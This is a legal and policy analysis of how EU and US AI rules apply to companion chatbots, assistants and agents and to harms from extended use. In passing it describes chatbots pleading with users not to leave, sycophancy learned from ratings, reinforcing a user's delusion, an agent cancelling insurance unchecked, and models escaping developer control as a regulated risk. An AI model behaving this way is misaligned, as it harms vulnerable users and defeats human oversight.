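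The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's definition of a "safety component" and added two definitions of company sizes. It left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

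### A scripted chatbot and a language model

Suppose a company launches a companion app called Mia. Writers have composed 3,000 messages and linked them in a decision tree. When a user taps "I had a bad day", Mia asks whether it was work, family or someone they miss, and each answer leads to another prepared question. At nine every evening, the app sends a message saying that Mia has been thinking about the user. Some people talk to it for three hours a night.

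A competitor offers the same character with the same evening message, but a language model writes the replies. Its users also stay for three hours.

Both products are machine-based, have an objective (keeping the user talking), produce content and influence a person through a screen. The language model also infers, and the European Commission cites language models as an example of AI that learns from unlabelled data. Mia follows a path that people specified in full, so it is a level 0 system and falls outside the definition under Recital 12.

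Mia may even fail the autonomy test. The Commission describes an autonomous system as one that produces an output nobody has "explicitly and exactly specified", and Mia's writers specified every sentence. Poretschkin and Naeven note that this makes autonomy almost the same requirement as inference. If autonomy just means automation, Mia and most ordinary software pass the test.

A small change in how the company builds Mia could bring it inside the definition. Mia would be a level 3 system if an algorithm used old chats to arrange the same 3,000 messages in the order that kept people talking longest, because the algorithm would have built the tree from data. It would stay at level 0 if analysts read those chats and built the same tree by hand, even though users would see identical messages. The company could also bring Mia inside the definition by having psychologists write rules for drawing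 conclusions about users from their answers, because that begins to resemble the early medical expert systems that the Commission counts as AI.

The two products could cause very similar dependence and withdrawal from other people, since a user can build their evenings around either one and stop calling friends. Mia is less likely to reinforce a delusion, because a script has no prepared reply that elaborates on one particular user's belief about their colleagues, whereas a language model can produce one immediately. The inference test therefore tracks a difference relevant to risk, but only for some of the harms.

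Because Mia falls outside the definition, its provider does not have to tell users they are talking to a machine and is not subject to the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. Losing the ban matters more, because breaches carry fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Data Protection Report. But even if Mia were covered, neither rule would require the provider to check whether users were becoming dependent, as with Product A.

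### Laws that ask whether a product simulates conversation

Some US states avoid the problem because they define a chatbot by what it does for the user. Gluck and Fryc place "simulates conversation" at the broad end of chatbot definitions, and several versions would cover both Mia and its competitor.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), which is already law, defines an AI chatbot as any "software application, web interface or computer program that simulates human conversation and interaction" in text or sound. Although the title refers to artificial intelligence, the definition does not require the software to use inference.

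Bills in other states reach a similar result by naming other kinds of software alongside AI. The Vermont Legislature's *H.784* (2026) covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithmic, or automated system" that generates information in a way that simulates conversation. The Arizona Legislature's *chatbot regulations; personal data; requirements* uses nearly the same test and adds that AI is included. Mia's provider might argue that showing a stored message isn't "generating" information, though that seems a weak defence when the software selects and displays the message. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act*, also a bill, copies the OECD's definition of AI almost word for word but extends "chatbot" to any "software program, or technological application" that simulates human-like interaction.

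Other definitions mention conversation but still require inference. An amendment before the South Dakota Legislature covers only "artificial intelligence" software whose primary function is to simulate conversation, and it defines artificial intelligence by inference. California's companion chatbot law, in *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, likewise requires an "artificial intelligence system" that gives "adaptive" responses. Mia would probably fall outside both definitions.

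Maine's broad definition also covers a parcel-tracking bot that greets its users. This does little harm in Maine, because the law is about disclosure in trade and commerce. If a legislature attached a demanding assessment duty to the same definition, it would need another way to exclude such bots.

### The four test products

Products A, B, C and D all meet the definition in Article 3(1) if they run on language models, as nearly all new products of these kinds do. Product A, the companion app, and Product B, the general assistant, both generate content. Product B's memory does not affect whether it meets the definition.

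Product C, the chatbot inside another service, is the only one that might fall outside this category, if the shop still uses a scripted menu. Many shops now combine a script for common questions with a language model for the rest. Poretschkin and Naeven classify a whole system by its most inferential component. Under that approach, the combination is an AI system even for a customer who sees only the script.

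Product D, the agent, makes decisions and acts on them in a user's accounts. It is far more autonomous than the others, but the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers them all, so Product D isn't in a different category here. Its autonomy can matter later, because the European Commission says providers should consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight.

Meeting the definition therefore has very little effect for modern chatbots, since most of the systems it covers have no duties under the Act. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the trained models underneath many of these products. For the systems themselves, the duty to manage risk depends largely on intended purpose, which is different from the objectives in Article 3(1). An objective can be implicit, and a model that has learned to win users' approval arguably has one. The intended purpose is the use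 the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For Product B, those documents describe help with recipes and spreadsheets.

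## High-risk and prohibited uses: classes drawn by purpose

Documents like these largely decide whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act, because they establish its intended purpose. Article 6 makes a system high-risk in either of two ways:

- Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess the product.
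- Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, such as ranking job applicants. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of them.

Intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of a system's classification under Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May. Putting a person in charge of the system doesn't change its class. The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and national authorities supervise that classification.

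### What high-risk status requires

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also use what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. Under Article 27, some deployers, including public bodies, must separately assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

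If Article 9 applied to a companion app, the provider would probably have to look for harm from extended interaction, because dependence is a foreseeable risk to health. Monitoring after sale could show changes over several months, but the Act gives no method for measuring them, and official standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

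### Why companionship is not on the list

The eight areas in Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. Within each area, only the uses it names count as high-risk. For example, the European Commission treats a chatbot that political campaigners use to win over voters as high-risk, but not one that neutrally tells people when and where to vote. Annex III doesn't list chatbots designed to persuade people to keep talking to them.

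The draft guidelines deal with companions in a single paragraph, which confirms that "language-based AI social companions are not specifically classified as high-risk". Most of the uses listed as high-risk involve an institution deciding something about a person, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or let them across a border. Article 6(3) follows the same logic by letting a provider exempt a listed system from the high-risk class if it only does a limited task around a decision, such as sorting documents, and doesn't profile anyone. The Commission explains that these systems typically don't materially influence the outcome. By that standard a companion chatbot looks harmless, because nobody uses it to decide anything about the user.

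The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it without a new law. But Article 7 allows additions only within the eight existing areas, and companionship doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Adding it would probably require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

An AI companion can also be high-risk under Annex I, but in fewer cases. If a provider sells it as a treatment for depression, it may be a medical device, and it would be high-risk if the device rules require third-party assessment. The same software sold as a supportive friend would probably not be covered by Annex I.

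EU toy-safety law is also in Annex I, but a chatbot doesn't become a safety component just because it is inside a talking teddy bear. The European Union's 2026 amendments tightened that term by requiring that a safety component be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which rules out functions that only provide assistance or convenience.

### General-purpose assistants in the May 2026 draft

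An assistant like Product B has no single use, and its provider may describe it as good for almost anything. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system is then high-risk, particularly if those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This could cover most general assistants, since a model that can summarise a CV can usually also rank a set of CVs.

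Suppose Product B's provider advertises "an assistant for everything" and sets no limits. Under the draft, the system is high-risk. The provider then forbids recruitment uses in its terms of service, but its website still has a video of a manager asking the assistant to choose between applicants. The system is still high-risk, because the Commission disregards a bare exclusion when the provider's own examples promote the excluded use.

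Finally, the provider removes the video and excludes every use in Annex III clearly and consistently across its terms, advertising and documentation, so the system is no longer high-risk. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft also leaves general-purpose systems out of the elections category if they have sufficient safeguards, for example if a chatbot refuses to give voting advice.

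The result matters to the lonely user, although that user's nightly conversations played no part in it. Under the first version, the assistant was intended for every use, including conversation, so the provider would arguably have had to consider dependence. Under the last version, the provider has no such duty because it changed what it said about job applicants, borrowers and voters, which it could do without mentioning companionship.

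Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines may still change. The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. The guidelines will not be binding even once adopted. The paragraph is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines the intended purpose as a use the provider intends, not one it failed to exclude.

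DLA Piper (2026) instead interprets the rules to mean that the user who chooses the specific use of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, and may take on a provider's obligations if that use is high-risk. Article 25 imposes those obligations on, for example, an employer that turns an ordinary assistant into a tool for ranking applicants. The original provider would normally have to cooperate with the employer, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes an exception if the provider expressly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

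None of this covers a person who uses an assistant at home for company. The Act does not count private, non-professional users as deployers, and seeking company isn't a high-risk use anyway.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 bans certain practices whether or not a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, counts nine of them, and the first two are the most relevant to companion chatbots. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, but only if all four of these conditions are met:

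1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion chatbot that pleads with users whenever they try to leave could meet the first condition, especially if its designers wrote the pleas to keep people talking. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because it isn't always manipulative and can come from training on users' ratings without anyone choosing it. The Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending it to, so lack of intent isn't a complete defence.

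The second and third conditions are easier to apply to some harms from extended interaction than to others. If a chatbot spends weeks endorsing a user's belief that their medicine is poison, and the user stops taking it, the user has made an identifiable decision, and there is a plausible account of how the chatbot distorted it. But people often withdraw from others without deciding to, as someone might when they gradually stop phoning their sister.

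Harms that build up over time can meet the harm condition. Recital 29 of the Act expressly includes them, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines list cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors for judging whether a harm is significant. A suicide attempt or a long psychotic episode would clearly qualify. A small rise in average loneliness, like the one suggested by the trial that blocked access to AI assistants, probably wouldn't, even if it affected millions of people.

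An authority that suspected a breach would have to show a change in behaviour, its cause and the resulting harm, using evidence that nobody had a duty to collect.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, materially distorts the person's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision.

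This ban is easier to apply to a companion app for teenagers than to one for adults, because age is a listed vulnerability and loneliness is not. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation either, because anyone may experience it. Lonely adults, the most obvious customers for companion apps, therefore get no extra protection for being lonely. Exploiting their loneliness could still breach Article 5(1)(a), but only if all four of its conditions are met.

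A user with a long-term psychotic illness might be covered on the ground of disability. Coverage is less clear for a user whose first delusion develops during the conversations, since that user may have had no disability at the start. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot "exploits" an illness that nobody has told it about.

The European Union's newest ban, from 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It applies to systems intended for this purpose, and also to any system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Providers must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

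A provider can hardly comply with the ban without testing what its system does, so the ban works much like an assessment duty. The provider can't escape it by describing a different purpose. Legislators could write a similar rule for emotional dependence, but it would be harder to enforce because investigators can't reproduce a user's four-month relationship with a system the way they can reproduce an image in seconds.

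### Emotion recognition

A companion chatbot is most likely to become high-risk through Annex III's category for emotion recognition. The Act defines this as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Words are not biometric data, so a chatbot can infer sadness from a typed message such as "I can't stop crying" without becoming an emotion recognition system.

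The European Commission notes in its draft that an AI companion may be high-risk if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. Detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system infers an emotion from it, such as happiness. The Commission also treats keystroke patterns as biometric data when a system uses them to categorise people, so an app that inferred sadness from typing rhythm might be covered, while one that only read the message wouldn't be.

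High-risk status would bring the full Article 9 process, which covers more than mistakes in recognising emotions. The provider of a voice companion would have to consider risks to health more generally, arguably including dependence. That duty would not apply to the provider of a text companion with the same character, memory and devoted users, so some providers could avoid it by removing only the voice analysis.

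The Commission associates these systems with unreliable readings and intrusion into people's private lives. The biometric condition makes sense for those problems, but it has little to do with whether someone becomes attached to a chatbot.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Article 50(1) is the provision most certain to apply to a companion. It requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person. People must be told this clearly, no later than the first interaction. The Commission published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on 20 July 2026, according to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026).

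To comply, a provider has to work out whether users might mistake the chatbot for a person and whether they will see the notice, but it doesn't have to find out how they are doing after many conversations.

Two other transparency rules add little. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. This helps people trace a fake image, but it does not help them notice their own dependence. Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them that the systems are in use.

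### When the rules apply

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025. The European Union attributed the delay in the final amendments mainly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III would have started to apply.

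| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans, including those on manipulation and exploited vulnerability |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and content marking for generative systems already on the market before August |
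| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products covered by Annex I |

The European Parliament and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, give the same dates. The duties that might make a provider study long-term effects therefore start last. Until December 2027, a provider does not have to carry out an Article 9 process, even for a voice companion that clearly meets the definition of emotion recognition.

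### Consequential decisions in Colorado

Some American legislators have also defined high-risk AI by the decisions it affects. The best-known example is Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024. Its original text defines a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

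In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Disputes continued afterward, so the 2024 text is a better guide to how this type of definition works than to companies' current duties in Colorado.

That text requires more of companies than a notice. Deployers of high-risk systems must generally complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. But the assessment mainly covers algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

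A nightly conversation with Product B falls outside the definition because it doesn't grant or deny the user anything. If the assistant tells the user that their friends don't understand them and the user stops seeing those friends, this may change the user's life more than a rejected loan application would, but friendship isn't one of the eight fields. Talking the user out of seeing a doctor wouldn't count either, because the user would have made the choice and no clinic or insurer would have refused them care.

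The 2024 text also exempts technology that answers questions and makes recommendations in natural language, if it has a policy against discriminatory or harmful content and isn't a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A separate rule requires companies to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. A companion app therefore has much the same duty as it does under Article 50.

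Widening the list of decisions wouldn't solve the problem, because the assessment would still test for discrimination. A companion chatbot could pass even if it made users of every race, age and sex equally dependent on it.

Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. California's privacy regulations take the same approach, using the term "significant decision" for decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, work and health care. A conversation that isn't used to make such a decision also falls outside both definitions.

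### The four test products

| Product | High-risk under the EU Act? | Bans on manipulation and exploitation | EU duty to disclose AI | Consequential decision in Colorado's 2024 text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, companion app | Only if, for example, it infers emotions from biometric data or is a medical device needing third-party assessment | Possible, most plausibly with children | Yes | No |
| B, general assistant | Under the draft, yes, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses | Possible, but hard to prove | Yes | Only if it is a substantial factor in a listed decision |
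| C, chatbot inside another service | Usually not | Possible, most plausibly with children | Yes | Usually not |
| D, agent | Depends on the stated purpose, as with B | Possible, but an ordinary mistake isn't manipulation | Yes, if it interacts directly with people | Possibly |

The result for Product A, the only one of the four sold for companionship, is the strangest. Its provider can advertise it for that purpose without making it high-risk. Product B is more likely to be high-risk because it can do office work.

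Product C's class depends on the service it is used in. A shop's chatbot that tracks parcels isn't high-risk, even if a customer mentions personal matters such as a divorce. If the shop moves it to a telephone line and has it judge callers' anger from their tone of voice, it becomes high-risk, because the European Commission gives call centres as an example of where emotion recognition is used.

If Product C is part of a very large social platform, the European Union examines it first through the risk assessment required by the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The provider may have to assess the chatbot because of the platform's size, even if the chatbot isn't high-risk.

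Agents aren't necessarily high-risk, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out. The Commission's draft treats linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting the ranking of applicants among several agents. Product D has no high-risk purpose when it manages one person's mail.

Colorado's wording might cover Product D more easily. If the agent cancels the user's health insurance in the fifth week, it has arguably made a decision with a material effect on the provision of insurance to a consumer. But the required assessment would still focus on discrimination, so it could easily miss that the user had stopped checking what the agent did.

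## General-purpose and frontier models: classes drawn by computing power

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. The European Parliament describes it as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Capabilities are hard to measure, so officials mostly count operations, the individual calculations that computers perform during training. A provider can change a product's intended purpose by rewriting its documents, but this doesn't change how many operations were used to train the underlying model.

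These rules include a demanding assessment duty for the companies behind the best-known chatbots, and unlike the high-risk rules it already applies.

### General-purpose models

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can become part of many different systems. It leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. The definition has no numerical threshold, so companies can't easily use it to tell whether a model is general enough.

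Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the values a model learns) on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations.

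The threshold is only indicative. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the threshold, isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is good at a wide range of tasks.

Nearly every model behind a modern chatbot meets this definition. The provider of such a model must normally document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider can do all of this without knowing how the model affects its users.

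### The systemic-risk class

The assessment duty applies only to a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model can enter this class in two ways under Article 51.

The first way is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The second way is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Its criteria include how many businesses and individuals use the model, so the Commission could in principle designate a popular model that falls below the threshold.

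A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts. The provider can then argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class. This is sensible because otherwise a company could use an untested safeguard to avoid the duty to test it.

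Providers in the class must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

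### A worked example

For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation of training compute:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of training operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

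Suppose the provider of Product B, the general assistant with memory, trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

This is just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the provider doubles the parameters and trains on the same data, the total becomes 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the Act presumes the model has high-impact capabilities. The larger model would probably be better at mathematics and programming. But the lonely adult who talks to it every night might not notice any difference, since both versions could have the same memory, warm tone and tendency to agree.

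The provider could also cross the line by keeping the model the same size and training it on 17 trillion tokens. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train. Another with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer used about eleven times as much data, so only the smaller model passes the 10²³ test.

These figures are also inexact. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true total for the first version of Product B's model could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

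Providers must include the computation used for fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and for generating private synthetic data, even data they later discard. But they don't have to include the computation used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A distilled model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would come to 1.2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, however large its parent was, though it might keep much of the parent's skill at conversation. The Commission generally treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, which could bring some distilled models back into the class, but the guidelines don't make this clear.

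The provider of Product A, the companion app, probably uses a model that another company trained. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the whole model on two billion tokens of affectionate conversation would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/2,500 of the threshold. The app's provider could therefore give the model a new personality, which may be what users become attached to, without taking on any duties for the model.

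### The risks that providers must assess

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail how providers can meet the systemic-risk duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident.
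- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations" or people who make high-stakes decisions, whether by persuading them, deceiving them or tailoring messages to each person.

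The Code adds that the danger of manipulation is greater in "multi-turn interactions" and when people can't detect the influence. The descriptions of the other three risks don't mention conversations with many exchanges.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start by compiling a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that they must draw on, including risks to "public mental health".

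They then narrow the list using three essential characteristics that the Code takes from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the companies and products that depend on the model). The Code also lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, such as wide reach and effects that are hard to reverse.

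### One dependent user, or millions

One user's growing dependence on Product B is not a systemic risk under this definition, because it has no significant impact on the EU market and doesn't spread. It isn't harmful manipulation either, because that category covers only large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, and this user is one lonely adult.

If the user died, a duty to report serious incidents could apply. The Act counts a single person's death or serious harm to their health as a serious incident if an incident or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. A provider in the systemic-risk class might therefore have to report a suicide that followed months of conversation, even though it never had to look for the user's earlier dependence.

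The same harm is much harder to classify when it occurs across millions of users. If 20 million Europeans used an assistant and 1% became dependent on it, 200,000 people would be affected. That could reasonably count as an effect on public health with a significant impact on the market. The harm could also spread across the value chain if other companies built chatbots on the same model.

The main obstacle is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. People became attached to Replika when its models were far weaker than today's. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, smaller open models confirmed users' delusions far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A provider could fairly argue that a harm that is worse in weaker models isn't specific to the strongest ones.

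A reasonable counterargument is that more capable models can remember more about a user, infer more from what they remember and persuade better, so they may create a kind of dependence that older models couldn't. The Code lists the ability to manipulate or persuade and the number of end-users as possible sources of systemic risk. It also refers to the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific evidence is incomplete, as it is for dependence.

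On balance, the text allows a provider to treat mass dependence as a systemic risk but doesn't clearly require it. The provider has to consider public mental health when it compiles its list of risks, but it can drop dependence at the next step by arguing that weaker models cause it too. That would be a defensible reading of the Act.

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting ask the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

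Harmful manipulation doesn't obviously cover a model that learned to flatter people because they rated flattering replies higher, even if the model has millions of users. Those users are a large population, but the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone, or perhaps the model, is pursuing an aim. The term would fit better if the provider had deliberately trained the model to discourage users from leaving.

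Parts of the Code would help a provider that chose to assess dependence. The duties concern models rather than whole systems, but evaluators must test a model in conditions that match how they expect people to use it, including the software around it. For Product B, that should mean testing with the memory switched on.

Time is more of a problem because the Code suggests that 20 business days are enough for most evaluations, which is much less time than four months of nightly conversation.

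Monitoring after release would be more useful, and the Code requires that too. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July the Commission's AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how information on real-world use could support risk assessments. This information could show whether people were using an assistant increasingly often, if the provider chose to look.

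### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act also rely on computing power but set the threshold ten times higher. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

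These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models, and it addressed harms involving the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

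| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million for the main duties | More than $500 million |
| Risk to assess | Systemic risk, including large-scale effects on public health | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Catastrophic risk, with the same figures |

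New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The two laws cover nearly the same harms.

Under SB 53, the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, and the model must have contributed in one of three ways. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

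If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in one year, the number of deaths would exceed California's threshold, but they would be separate events, and the definition requires a single incident. Encouraging a despairing user also doesn't clearly match any of the specified types of conduct. Dependence and loneliness are even further outside the definition, since they usually involve neither deaths nor property damage.

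This is a reasonable definition of a catastrophe, and the legislators weren't trying to regulate companionship. But as a result, a company can comply fully with the leading US laws on advanced AI without studying the harms for which people most often sue chatbot companies.

### Whether computing power still identifies the strongest models

A computing-power threshold is useful only if it covers the models legislators had in mind. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but defends it as simple to estimate. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it exists.

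The EU's threshold is becoming too low for its purpose. The chairs who drafted the Code assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were about to pass it and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. An internal note from February 2026 kept a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

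California's threshold could instead become too high as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new training method halves that computation, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations takes 8 × 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold with the same abilities.

That model would not count as a "frontier model" in California, even if it were among the most capable in the world. Its developer might still count as a large frontier developer because of another model, but the law's requirements for releasing a new frontier model would not apply to this one.

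Computing power is still somewhat useful as a test, since a company with a great deal of it can probably build powerful models. But a fixed threshold is unlikely to separate the strongest models from the rest for long. The EU's threshold includes models well behind the frontier, and California's could eventually exclude some frontier models.

Both laws allow for revision. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, for example to account for better algorithms. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

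However, updating the thresholds to match the frontier more closely could make them less useful for addressing harm from extended interaction. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶, providers of some widely used assistants might no longer have to assess systemic risk, even though those assistants could be just as likely to make people dependent as before.

The number of users would be a better guide to this kind of harm. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm has studied a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. But the February note listed further work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to postpone.

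### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already uses the number of users in this way. It has special duties for "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates them individually. At least once a year, each must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of its service, and then reduce them.

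"Systemic risk" has a different meaning here. Article 34 of the DSA lists four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being"

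The last category fits harm from extended interaction much better than anything in the AI Act's definition, because it covers mental well-being directly and the risk doesn't have to be specific to advanced capabilities. The DSA's preamble also mentions interface design that may encourage "behavioural addictions". If an assistant made many of its 50 million EU users dependent, and the DSA's duties covered its conversations, its provider could hardly leave that dependence out of the risk assessment.

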